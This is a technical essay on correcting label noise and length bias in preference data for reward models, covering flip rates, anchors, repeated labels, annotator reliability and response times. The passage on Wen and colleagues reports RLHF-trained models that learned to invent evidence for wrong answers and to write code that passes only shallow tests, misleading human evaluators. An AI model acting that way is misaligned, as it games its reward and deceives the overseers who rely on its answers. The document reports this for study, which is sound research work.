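Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use anchors to resolve another ambiguity in preference data. When annotators split evenly over a pair, they may all find the responses about equal, or they may have strong opposing views. The Bradley–Terry model assigns a small reward gap in both cases. A Gaussian reward model tries to tell them apart by giving each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. Each time someone judges the response, its value to that person is a draw from the normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation. The probability of preferring response 1 is then

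Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, an S-shaped curve similar to σ.

Fang and colleagues prove that preferences alone do not identify this model. Adding a constant to every mean leaves every preference probability unchanged, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and so does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. For example, means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 predict that 76% of people prefer the first response, and so do means of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 10. Neither change affects which response has the higher mean, so this ambiguity is less serious than the one about length.

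Their solution is to label individual responses as well as pairs. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, which record whether its value reaches a lower threshold τ₁ and a higher threshold τ₂. We can think of these as the marks for "acceptable" and "good". If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of reaching the two thresholds, then

Φ⁻¹(q₁) = (r − τ₁)/s and Φ⁻¹(q₂) = (r − τ₂)/s.

These are two equations in two unknowns. Subtracting one from the other gives

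s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)),

and r is then τ₁ + sΦ⁻¹(q₁). Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response reaches the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time. The values of Φ⁻¹ are about 1 and 0, so s is 2 and r is 1. A single threshold would leave one equation in two unknowns.

This proof does not use the preference labels. Enough threshold labels determine r and s on their own, so the model recovers the standard of whoever supplies them. Preference datasets rarely include quality labels for single responses, so Fang and colleagues generated them with AI. They took the labels in one version from the scores of an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and in two others from DeepSeek-V4 language models acting as judges. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores.

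Suppose the judge values each response correctly except that it adds δ points per word. Then r + δℓ replaces r in both equations for a response of ℓ words. The δℓ term cancels in the subtraction, so the estimate of s is still correct, but the estimated mean becomes r + δℓ. If δ is 0.015, the 150-word milk response gains about 2 points over the 20-word one. The two thresholds still identify a unique reward function, but it includes the judge's length bias.

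The human preference labels could reveal this bias only if they conflicted with the judge's labels. If people reward length less than the judge does, no single reward function fits both kinds of label exactly. The developer then knows that people and the judge treat length differently, but not which is right. If both overreward length by the same amount, their labels don't conflict.

Fang and colleagues did take some care over length. They told the DeepSeek judges not to let length affect their judgment and asked for six separate scores, with completeness counting for 20% of the total and conciseness for 10%. These weights are a normative assumption about what longer answers are worth, and making it explicit helps. But the judges may not follow the instruction to ignore length. To test how well the method tolerates bad anchors, Fang and colleagues randomly changed up to 40% of the threshold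 labels in a simulation, and the method still did better than a Gaussian model without anchors. Random changes are close to uniform noise, so this test provides little evidence about how the method performs when judges favour long responses.

The method also improved accuracy on real data. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, a model trained on one preference dataset scored 71.7% with the Bradley–Terry loss and 82.1% with Skywork's threshold labels. Skywork itself scored 93.1%, so some of the improvement may come from copying a better reward model rather than from separating the mean and the standard deviation.

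### Correcting one length bin with expert labels

A clean subset can correct the labels without any anchors. Consider all the pairs in which one response is 100 to 150 words longer than the other, and suppose annotators choose the longer response in 75% of them. Experts then study some of these pairs without a time limit, until they have 400 in which the shorter response is better and 400 in which the longer one is. Annotators had picked the longer response in 160 of the first 400 pairs and the shorter response in 20 of the other 400. The flip rates are therefore 40% and 5%, and the general formula gives

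p = (0.75 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.40) = 0.35 / 0.55 ≈ 0.64.

The longer response is truly better in about 64% of the pairs, and about 18% of the annotators' labels are wrong. Correcting the labels lowers the log-odds in favour of the longer response from 1.10 to 0.56. If the responses are equal apart from length, about half of the apparent preference for length is real and the rest is labelling error.

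The two flip rates have standard errors of 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points. If there are 100,000 pairs of this kind, the 75% figure is almost exact. The estimate of p then has a standard error of about 2.1 points and a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 68%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the expert labels, so collecting more ordinary labels would hardly reduce it. The uncertainty also grows quickly as the sum of the flip rates approaches 1, because the formula for p divides by 1 minus that sum.

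The calculation assumes that the pairs sent to the experts are chosen at random from each of the two groups. If a developer instead sends the pairs on which annotators disagreed, because mistakes are likely there, the measured flip rates would be too high for the other pairs. If the true flip rate for labels that should favour the shorter response is 30%, rather than the measured 40%, the longer response is better in 69% of the pairs.

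A developer with a simple random sample does not need the correction, because the share of pairs in which the experts prefer the longer response already estimates p. With 800 pairs, the standard error would be about 1.7 points. The correction is more useful when the developer measures the flip rates once and applies them to other data, such as a new batch of labels from the same annotators.

### When the experts are wrong

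If the experts' labels also contain errors, the formula gives the rate at which the experts would prefer the longer response, whether or not they are right. Suppose the longer response is better in half of the pairs, and the experts wrongly prefer it in 27% of the other half. They favour the longer response in 64% of all pairs, and the developer gets the same answer as before. Professional knowledge may not prevent such errors. When Yang and colleagues reversed the length gap between legal documents, practising lawyers changed their preferences considerably, and it is unclear how much of that change was a mistake.

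Under the Bradley–Terry standard, an expert's label is a random draw, so an annotator who disagrees with it has not necessarily made an error. Two careful people who judge a pair with a reward gap of zero disagree half the time. The developer should therefore compare the overall rates, 75% for the annotators and 64% for the experts, rather than treat each disagreement as a flipped label.

### Whether flip rates carry over

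It is harder to defend the assumption that flip rates carry over from pairs experts can check to pairs they cannot. Experts can establish whether a proof is valid or a date is correct, but they have no comparable way to check which of two condolence letters is better. The next table keeps the observed 75% and the 5% flip rate from the example, and varies the flip rate for pairs in which the shorter response is better.

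| Flip rate when the shorter response is better | Longer response truly better |
|---|---|
| 20% | 73% |
| 40% | 64% |
| 55% | 50% |
| 60% | 43% |

If annotators flip 40% of labels on checkable pairs and 60% on the others, correcting the other labels with the 40% rate gives an estimate in which the wrong response wins a majority. Experiments that compare human judgments with known answers give some idea of how much flip rates vary in practice.

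Hosking and colleagues tested whether an assertive tone hides factual errors. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer in either a cautious, uncertain way or an authoritative, persuasive way, and collected 1,500 responses, including some with other instructions or none. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each response, with advice to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked 300 responses themselves. The table excludes refusals. Its last column shows the largest share of errors the crowdworkers could have caught, calculated as if every error they marked was real.

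| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers report a factual error | Researchers report a factual error | Largest share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Crowdworkers therefore missed at least 43% of the errors in cautious responses and at least 91% in authoritative ones. They reported the fewest errors in the responses in which the researchers found the most. The noise is feature-dependent, so correcting all responses with one average flip rate would still leave the authoritative ones looking too accurate.

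The researchers' sample has only about 60 responses per instruction, so the error rates are uncertain by around 5 points. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. But the difference between 57% and 9% is probably too large for these problems to explain.

Other features may matter much less. When Hosking and colleagues varied the complexity of the language instead, crowdworkers could have caught at most 20% of the errors in simple responses and 24% in complex ones. A flip rate measured on simple responses would have been fairly accurate for complex ones, at least for factual errors. In a separate comparison, ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem. That comparison had no expert labels, so the rise could reflect preference or error.

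Flip rates can also change when developers train the model that writes the responses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared human judgments of a model's answers before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage. They also saw the model's choice and its argument for it. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and the researchers checked their verdicts with an average of 34 tests per program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

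| | Judgments that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

RLHF hardly changed how often the model was right, but evaluators approved its answers more often. Wen and colleagues measured approval of wrong answers only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a change in which questions it failed. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained. The trained models had learned to invent or select supporting evidence for wrong answers, and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try. Evaluators had only three minutes for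 a passage of about 5,000 tokens, so people with more time might make fewer mistakes.

A clean subset can go out of date when training changes the kind of answers a model gives. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and evaluators reject 30% of the correct ones and approve 65% of the wrong ones. They approve about 68% of the answers overall. If the developer corrects for noise using the approval rate for wrong answers measured before training, when it was 41%, the corrected estimate will be that more than 90% of the answers are correct. To avoid this, the developer would need new expert labels after each such change.

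Neither experiment varied length on its own. The closest evidence is a study by Kabir and colleagues (2023) that Hosking and colleagues cite. People preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The researchers attributed this preference partly to ChatGPT's wordy style, but its answers differed from the human ones in tone and content as well as length.

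In a cleaner experiment, researchers would take questions with known answers and write a right and a wrong answer to each, both in several lengths. Counting annotators' mistakes for each combination would give the flip rates at every length gap, separately for pairs in which the longer answer is right and pairs in which the shorter one is. A developer could then correct for annotators missing factual errors in long answers. The experiment would not show how to judge two correct answers that differ only in padding, because both match the answer key.

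## What repeated labels, annotator identities and response times add

Even without known correct labels, developers can ask several people to label each pair, record who gave which label, and time every choice. This lets them answer some questions that they could not answer from single anonymous labels. But these records describe only how people choose, so developers cannot tell from them whether a habit that all the annotators share is a mistake.

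### Why three labels can be enough

Suppose several annotators label the same item with the same flip rates, e₊ and e₋, and their labels are independent given the true label. Liu, Cheng and Zhang prove that three informative labels of this kind are necessary and sufficient to identify the item's flip rates, up to swapping the classes. With two classes, a label is informative unless e₊ + e₋ equals 1. The usual requirement that e₊ + e₋ be below 1 rules out the swapped solution.

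Let q₁ be the probability that one label is positive, q₂ the probability that two labels are both positive, and q₃ the probability that three labels are all positive. Two labels give us only q₁ and q₂, which is two equations for the three unknowns p, e₊ and e₋. A third label adds the missing equation. Liu, Cheng and Zhang give two explanations that two labels cannot tell apart:

| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
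|---|---|---|
| True probability p | 70% | 80% |
| Flip rate e₊ | 20% | 24.2% |
| Flip rate e₋ | 20% | 7% |
| One label is positive | 62% | 62% |
| Two labels are both positive | 46% | 46% |
| Exactly two of three labels are positive | 30% | 34% |
| Exactly one of three labels is positive | 18% | 14% |

With two classes, we can solve the three equations directly. The sum S and product M of 1 − e₊ and e₋ are

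S = (q₃ − q₁q₂) / (q₂ − q₁²) and M = Sq₁ − q₂,

and 1 − e₊ and e₋ themselves are the solutions of t² − St + M = 0. For explanation 1, q₃ is 0.3608, so S is 1 and M is 0.16. The solutions are 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 20% for both flip rates.

The formula fails if q₂ equals q₁², which means annotators agree no more often than they would by chance. It also requires the exact probabilities, and three labels on one item are only a single draw from them. A developer therefore has to estimate q₁, q₂ and q₃ from many items that look alike, and assume that those items share the same p and flip rates.

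Liu, Cheng and Zhang base their proof on a theorem that Joseph Kruskal published in the 1970s about inferring a hidden cause from several observations. For each label, we write a table with one row for each true class, listing the probabilities of the possible observed labels. The table's Kruskal rank is the largest number k for which every set of k rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. With two classes, the rank is 2 if the rows differ and 1 if they are the same. Kruskal's condition is that the ranks of all the tables add up to at least

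2K + n − 1,

where K is the number of classes and n the number of labels. Every class must also have a probability above zero. For two classes and three labels the threshold is 6, which three informative labels just reach. Two informative labels have a total of 4 and need 5. If one of three annotators ignores the item, the total is 5 instead of the required 6, but adding a fourth, informative annotator raises both the total and the threshold to 7. The tables can differ, so the annotators don't need to have the same flip rates.

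Nguyen and colleagues find that an item with C classes needs at least 2C − 1 labels. They treat the labels as repeated rolls of one of C loaded dice, without knowing which die was picked. For ten classes they require 19 labels, while Liu, Cheng and Zhang require three. The lower count relies on informative labels, which with ten classes means that none of the table's ten rows is a weighted sum of the others. Nguyen and colleagues object that it is unclear what this demands of an annotator. The disagreement does not affect preference labels, because they have two classes and both counts are then three.

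Nguyen and colleagues avoid the cost of extra labels by generating them from the labels of similar items. In preference data, this would copy any length-related errors between similar pairs.

### Three worlds in which 70% of labels favour a

The theorem assumes that all annotators are trying to report the same true label, and that the item's features don't determine which label is true. Preference pairs may not meet these assumptions. The following comparison is derived from the theorem's premises and is not a result from the paper. Suppose three annotators label each pair in a large group of pairs that look alike, and 70% of all labels favour response a.

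| World | Where the 70% comes from | All three labels agree |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed truth | a is better in every pair, and each annotator independently errs 30% of the time | 37% |
| Personal preferences | 70% of people prefer a, 30% prefer b, and nobody errs | 37% |
| Shared draw | a is better in a random 70% of the pairs, and every annotator reports the better response without error | 100% |

The 37% is 0.7³ + 0.3³, the chance that three independent labels all favour a or all favour b. A developer who observes it can rule out the shared draw but cannot tell whether 30% of the labels are wrong or none are. Collecting more labels per pair does not help, because however many there are, the number favouring a has the same binomial distribution under a fixed truth as under personal preferences.

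This does not contradict the theorem, because its premises fail in both of these worlds. Under a fixed truth, "b is better" has probability zero, and under personal preferences the annotators have no common true label to report. In both, q₂ = q₁² = 0.49, so the formula for S becomes zero divided by zero. The shared draw meets the premises, and the formula correctly gives flip rates of zero.

However, perfect agreement would not prove that the labels are right. Suppose a is better in only 50% of the pairs, and in another 20% its padding fools every annotator. The annotators still always agree, and 70% of the labels still favour a. The theorem excludes this case by assuming independent errors, but padding that one annotator mistakes for substance will often fool others too.

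Repeated labels can also be used to test the earlier equivalence between annotator 1, who values length, and annotator 2, who mistakes it for quality. Suppose two responses differ only in length and the length term is ln 3, so both kinds of annotator pick the longer response 75% of the time. Three annotators who value length all agree on 44% of such pairs, and so do three who mistake it for quality, if their judgments vary independently. But suppose a single random draw decided which response was truly better for everyone, and each annotator then independently flipped half of the labels that should favour the shorter one. All three would agree 62.5% of the time, so we could detect the errors from repeated labels. However, it is hard to see what such a shared draw would represent for a single pair. If the true label is a Bradley–Terry draw or a personal preference, each annotator has their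 own, and if it is the response with the higher reward, it isn't random.

Even if nobody errs, pairwise comparisons may not show how preferences differ between people. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a result of Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices from varied annotators do not identify the distribution of their preferences, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. For example, half of a population might rank three responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair of responses then splits the population evenly, as it would in a population where all six possible rankings were equally common. Full rankings would show that B always comes second in the first population. Annotator identities can provide some of the same information, because they link one person's choice between A and B to that person's choice between B and C.

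### Giving each annotator a reliability

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a model in which each annotator has their own flip rates, which are the same for every item. Their procedure starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each annotator's flip rates. It then revises the guess by giving more weight to the more reliable annotators. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

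Disagreement between annotators can reveal how reliable each one is without an answer key. For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo label the same pairs, in which a and b are equally likely to be better. They err independently, and each is equally accurate whichever response is better. Ana and Ben agree on 74% of the pairs, Ana and Cleo on 58%, and Ben and Cleo on 56%. Let c be 2 × accuracy − 1 for each person. Under these assumptions, the product of two people's c values is 2 × their agreement rate − 1, which gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Ana's c squared is therefore 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so her c is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 60% for Cleo.

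Now suppose that in a random 20% of the pairs, padding makes the worse response look better to all three annotators, and that each still reports which response looks better as accurately as before. Their agreement rates do not change, so the model still estimates their accuracies at 90%, 80% and 60%, but their actual accuracies are 74%, 68% and 56%. A fourth annotator, Dina, is not misled by the padding and is always right. She disagrees with the others' shared impression in 20% of the pairs, so the model estimates her accuracy at 80%, below Ana's. The model estimates how often each annotator's labels match the group's shared impression, including its bias.

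Researchers have added reliabilities to the Bradley–Terry model in two main ways, which Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) compare in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*. In Crowd-BT, annotator k makes a Bradley–Terry choice and reports it correctly with probability η, so the probability of choosing a is

ησ(gap) + (1 − η)σ(−gap).

Other models multiply the reward gap by a trust score α, which gives σ(α × gap). A score near zero means the annotator chooses almost at random, and a negative score means they tend to pick the worse response. A method that learns α can reverse such an annotator's labels instead of discarding them. Neither formula allows for errors that depend on which response is longer, and nor do the common models of carelessness.

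Hosseini and colleagues prove that the trust-score model identifies the rewards and trust scores up to a change of scale and an added constant, if the comparisons connect all the items and the annotators overlap on enough of them. The scale can be negative, because reversing the sign of every reward and every trust score cancels out and leaves the likelihood unchanged. A reward gap of 2 with a trust score of 0.5 gives a 73% preference for a, and so does a gap of −2 with a score of −0.5. Ana, Ben and Cleo's agreement rates have the same ambiguity, since they also fit accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% with every true label reversed.

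Hosseini and colleagues choose between the two solutions by starting training with all rewards at zero and all annotators equally trusted, so the first update follows the majority. In simulations with three reliable annotators and one who favoured the worse option, this method found the correct direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable annotator and three who favoured the worse option, it found the reversed direction every time. When training started from large random rewards instead, it found the correct direction in only 36% of the runs with a reliable majority. The researchers could check these results because they knew the simulated annotators' reliabilities. With real annotators, the assumption that most are reliable has to come from another source.

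That assumption is reasonable for excluding people who deliberately pick worse responses, but it doesn't correct for length bias in the majority. If all annotators overrate length equally, the fitted reward again includes the length term, and every annotator gets a high trust score.

Identities are more informative when annotators treat length differently. Suppose the labels show length coefficients of 0.5 points per 100 words for Ana, 1 for Ben and 1.5 for Cleo. The developer learns that Cleo gives length more credit than Ana, which they couldn't learn from anonymous labels. But the labels don't show how much length is really worth. Ana could be right, with the other two overrating length, or Cleo could be right, with the others underrating it. All three could also be reporting their own tastes correctly.

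### What response times reveal about preferences

A choice made in three seconds seems to express a clearer preference than one made after a minute's hesitation, and economists and psychologists have found some support for this. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) note in *Revealed strength of preference* that people often decide faster when their preference is stronger.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) turn this regularity into a method in *Time Will Tell*, a working paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2021. They first show that without assumptions about noise, choice frequencies reveal no preference. Suppose 70% of people prefer a by 1 point and 30% prefer b by 4 points. Most people choose a, but b is better by half a point on average. The same problem can arise with one person whose judgment varies from day to day.

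Their solution assumes that people decide faster when they perceive a larger difference in value at that moment, but it doesn't require knowing the exact relation between speed and value. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that a is at least as good as b on average if, for every time limit, the choices made within it favour a at least as often as b. In the example, the people who strongly prefer b choose first, so the condition fails and the method draws no conclusion. If b's supporters had chosen more slowly than a's, the condition would have held, and their preferences would have been too weak to outweigh the majority's.

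The Bradley–Terry model meets this condition once we add the assumption about speed, and so does the drift-diffusion model, which many psychologists use for quick decisions. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence for the two options accumulates with random fluctuations until it reaches a boundary at b for one option or −b for the other. The average rate of accumulation, called the drift v, equals the difference in value. The probability of choosing the first option is σ(2bv), as in a Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of 2bv (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026, *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*). The table shows the model's predictions if a choice between equally good responses takes 40 seconds on average.

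| Reward gap | Share choosing the better response | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40 seconds |
| 1 | 73% | 37 seconds |
| 3 | 95% | 24 seconds |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 4 seconds |

When annotators' preferences differ, fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to all of them does not generally recover their average preference. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together do identify it, even if each anonymous annotator makes only one choice. Their proof assumes that every annotator follows the drift-diffusion model with the same boundary, which can be unknown. On simulated data and on an existing dataset of choices between payments at different times, their method did about as well as one that was given the boundary, while a method that used only choices had a bias that did not go away. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows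 that labels alone are not always enough for a model to adapt to a new person's preferences from a few examples, but that labels and response times together are enough under a drift-diffusion model.

Response times can also separate some cases of the fixed-truth and personal-preference worlds. Suppose everyone sees the same slight advantage in a, and 70% choose it. The reward gap is then 0.85, and choices take 38 seconds on average. If instead 70% of people favour a by a reward gap of 6 and 30% favour b by the same gap, the average is 13 seconds. The times distinguish hesitation from firm disagreement, but annotators misled by padding may choose as quickly as people who really prefer the padded response.

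### Fast choices based on length

The models that use response times do not separate systematic mistakes from utility. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues define the utility difference as the average of the differences that people perceive, so noise averages to zero by definition. If annotators consistently overrate longer responses, the excess becomes part of the estimated utility. In the drift-diffusion model, annotators 1 and 2 both accumulate evidence at a rate that includes the length term. Their choices and response times then have the same distribution, so measuring response times does not help distinguish them.

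An annotator who picks the longer response without reading chooses quickly because they need little evidence, which the drift-diffusion model represents as a low boundary. A method that assumes the same boundary for everyone treats the speed as evidence of a strong preference. In the table above, an average time of 4 seconds corresponds to a reward gap of 20 points.

A few such annotators can outweigh all the others. Suppose nine out of ten annotators read carefully and favour the shorter response by 1 point, while the tenth picks the longer one in about 4 seconds. The longer response gets only about 34% of the labels. But if the model estimates the tenth annotator's preference at 20 points, the average gap becomes (20 − 9)/10, or 1.1 points in favour of the longer response, so using response times reverses a correct majority. Echenique and colleagues' estimate of the boundary also depends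 most heavily on the fastest choices, so annotators who do not read could distort it for everyone.

Discarding fast choices is not a safe remedy either, although the title of a physics paper by Linn, Lawley and colleagues (2024), *Fast decisions reflect biases; slow decisions do not*, seems to support it. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) warn against inferring from speed alone that a choice was intuitive, because people also choose quickly when the options are easy to tell apart. A developer who deleted every quick label would lose many of the pairs in which one response is obviously better.

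Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers will need to separate the time annotators spend deciding from the time they spend reading. Long responses take longer to read, so a model that ignores reading time would underestimate how strongly annotators prefer one long response to another.

Few developers can try these methods on existing data, since standard preference datasets do not include response times. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *ResponseRank* on MultiPref, which has labels from 227 crowdworkers and four annotations per pair. Their method ranks comparisons by a signal of preference strength, such as response time, without assuming a drift-diffusion model. It then trains the reward model to give larger gaps to comparisons with stronger signals. It compares times only within each annotator's labels, because people differ in speed. Even so, response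 time did not help. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the workers' other tasks, such as writing justifications, may have obscured the relation between time and preference.

Agreement among the four annotators worked better as a signal of preference strength. Using it raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a separate test, by 3.0 percentage points over the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Agreement is probably a good guide when annotators make unrelated mistakes. But if they all overrate length, they will agree most often on pairs with the largest length gaps, and the method will train the reward model to prefer the longer response in those pairs by an even wider margin.

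## What assumptions about the pattern of errors achieve

If errors follow a known pattern, the labels on some items are evidence about the flip rates on others, and one label per item may be enough to identify those rates. Researchers have proposed many such patterns, mostly for photographs. Several are plausible for length-related errors, but most of those fit equally well for annotator 1, who values length, and annotator 2, who mistakes it for quality.

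### Neighbours that share a true label

Liu, Cheng and Zhang describe a way to obtain the three labels their theorem requires when each item has only one. If every item has the same true label and annotator flip rates as its two nearest neighbours in feature space, the three items' labels can stand in for three labels of one item. The paper cites measurements on image data in which more than 99% of items shared a true label with their neighbours when the features came from a network trained on clean labels. With a network trained on noisy labels, the figure was usually around 80%.

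The assumption that neighbouring examples share a true label is plausible for photographs, because the nearest neighbours of a cat picture are mostly other cats. It is less plausible for preference pairs. Changing one sentence of the milk answer could make it wrong without moving it far in feature space. And if the true label is a Bradley–Terry draw, three pairs with the same reward gap of 1 have the same true label only 41% of the time.

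The method can also find errors where there are none. Suppose the longer response has the higher reward everywhere, and annotator 1, who makes no errors, picks it 90% of the time in half of the neighbourhoods and 60% of the time in the other half. The equations for three labels give flip rates of 10% and 60%, and wrongly imply that the shorter response is better throughout the second half. This happens because the equations allow neighbourhoods to differ only in their true label, so a weaker preference for the longer response looks like a preference for the shorter one.

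### One flip rate for each length gap

A developer can also assume that flip rates are constant within groups of items. If the noise depends on length, the developer could call the longer response a, sort the pairs into bands by length gap, and assume a single e₊ and a single e₋ within each band. This would suit annotators who pick the longer response without reading. Under this assumption, the noise within a band is class-conditional, so a few anchor points or expert labels can determine the band's flip rates, and the usual formula corrects every pair in it.

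Annotator 2 reads both responses and overrates length, which breaks the assumption. Suppose the length term is ln 3 in one band of pairs. Apart from length, the longer response is 3 points worse in a third of these pairs, equally good in a third, and 3 points better in a third. In a large random sample, experts find that annotator 2 flips 24% of the labels that should favour the shorter response and none of the others. The table shows what happens if the developer applies the 24% rate to the whole band.

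| Gap d apart from length | Actual flip rate e₋ | Annotator 2 picks the longer response | Longer response truly better | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 9% | 13% | 5% | −15% |
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 66% | 98% | 95% | 98% |
| Whole band | 24% | 62% | 50% | 50% |

The estimate for the band as a whole is right, but all three estimates inside it are wrong. For pairs with equal content, the correction removes only about a third of the excess. The −15% estimate is impossible, which shows that the flip rate is not constant. Without the experts, the developer could conclude only that a constant e₋ would be at most 13%, the lowest observed rate in the band.

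Splitting the band again by content gap does not solve the problem, because all the pairs in each smaller group have the same p, leaving the developer with one observed probability and three unknowns. The split also requires a measure of content that is free of length bias. A useful group needs pairs with different true probabilities and the same flip rates. No such group exists for annotator 2 at any one length gap, because the content gap determines both the true probability and the flip rates.

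### Smooth flip rates and mixtures of parts

Another possible assumption is that flip rates change gradually between similar items. Cheng, Liu and colleagues train a network to predict each item's flip rates and penalise it when near neighbours with the same observed label get different rates. The assumption is plausible for length, since an annotator who errs at a gap of 130 words should err about as often at 131. But it rules out neither annotator, because annotator 2's flip rates already change gradually and annotator 1's are zero everywhere, so they don't change at all. The paper suggests that unlimited data should determine the flip rates uniquely under this assumption. The smoothness penalty cannot do this alone, and the method first extracts a set of items whose true labels it treats as known.

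Yang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network*, explain how this extraction works. They assume a maximum flip rate and keep the items on which one label's observed probability exceeds

(1 + maximum flip rate) / 2.

If flip rates are at most 40%, the threshold is 70%. A label with a true probability of 50% or less can have a noisy probability of at most 50% plus 40% of the remaining 50%, which is 70%. Any label whose noisy probability is above the threshold must therefore be the more probable true label. A second network then learns flip rates from the items with such labels and predicts them for the rest.

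The guarantee depends on the assumed maximum flip rate, which can't be determined from the noisy labels alone. If the longer response is 0.2 points worse apart from length, annotator 2 still picks it 71% of the time. A developer who assumed a 40% maximum would wrongly certify it as better, because the actual flip rate there is 47%. A 70% maximum would be safe in this example, but it would raise the threshold to 85%. The second network would then learn only from lopsided pairs, on which annotators may err differently.

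*Part-dependent Label Noise* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) assumes that people judge an object by its parts. The method rebuilds an item's features as a weighted combination of parts, then uses the same weights to average the parts' flip rates. An item that is 60% a part with a flip rate of 10% and 40% a part with a flip rate of 50% has a flip rate of 26%. To find the rates for the parts, the method needs at least as many anchor points in each class as there are parts. On CIFAR-10 photographs with half of the labels wrong, it was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods.

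This could be a decent approximation for length. In the earlier example of three equally good responses, the undetectable errors have a flip rate of zero when there is no length gap, 50% when the gap is 65 words and 80% when it is 130 words. If the two extremes serve as the parts, the method predicts 40% at 65 words instead of 50%. Anchors are again hard to find, because certifying a pair with a 130-word gap and nearly equal content as an anchor requires deciding what the extra words are worth.

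### Features as extra votes

Features can also take the place of additional annotators. If the items in a group have constant flip rates, and several features are independent of one another once the true label is known, each feature works like a vote on that label. Liu, Cheng and Zhang prove that with K classes, K informative features of this kind and one noisy label per item are enough to identify the flip rates. Preference pairs have two classes, so they need only two features. If nobody knows which items share flip rates, the requirement rises to 2GK − 1 features for G groups. For preference pairs, that means 7 features for two groups and 39 for ten.

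On CIFAR-10 with feature-dependent errors in 40% of the labels, the estimated flip rates were off by an average of 8.4 percentage points when the features came from a network trained on the noisy labels, and by 2.5 points when they came from a network trained to separate independent factors.

For preference pairs, the independence is hard to believe, because longer responses tend to have more facts, lists and caveats whether or not they are better. The observed label must also be independent of the features once the true label is known, and this fails by definition when annotators choose by length. Suppose verbosity makes a response longer, more likely to contain a list, and more likely to be preferred. Verbosity is then the hidden cause that best explains all three, so the method would recover it as the true label and estimate that the annotators are fairly accurate judges of it.

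### Causal models

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model*, use information about how a dataset was generated. In a collection of photographed house numbers, the digit determines what the photograph looks like. The photographs therefore form clusters that roughly match the digits, which a model can learn without any labels. The model needs some reliable labels to identify which digit each cluster represents, and the labels that disagree with their cluster give information about the flip rates.

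The paper notes that in some datasets the features determine the label instead. Preference data seem to work this way, because the two responses exist before the label and their content determines which is better. A million unlabelled answers to the milk question would show how chatbots write about milk, but not whether padding is a fault. A pair is an exception if someone told a model to write one good response and one bad one, as with the legal documents in *JudgmentBench*, because the intended label is then already recorded.

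A second causal approach does let features determine the true label. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2024) divides an item's features into a noise-resistant part, which determines the true label, and a noise-sensitive part, which contributes to errors. The paper proves that its version of the flip rates is identifiable if a model recovers the noise-sensitive part. Deciding whether length belongs to that part means answering the original question, because length is noise-resistant if annotator 1 produced the labels and noise-sensitive if annotator 2 did. In practice, the method trains two networks and treats the labels they fit most easily as true, but a preference for longer responses is easy to fit whichever annotator produced the labels.

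### Rare outliers and symmetric errors

Some researchers have made assumptions for preference data in particular. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat errors as rare outliers. They add a separate number δ to the reward gap of each pair and assume that δ is zero for nearly all of them. Training penalises the total size of the δs, so the fitted model explains most labels by rewards and only a few by errors. In a simplified setting, they prove that the squared error of the estimated rewards is at most proportional to

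(4s + CN) / n,

where n is the number of labelled pairs, s is the number with a nonzero δ, N is the number of possible prompt–response combinations, and C is a constant.

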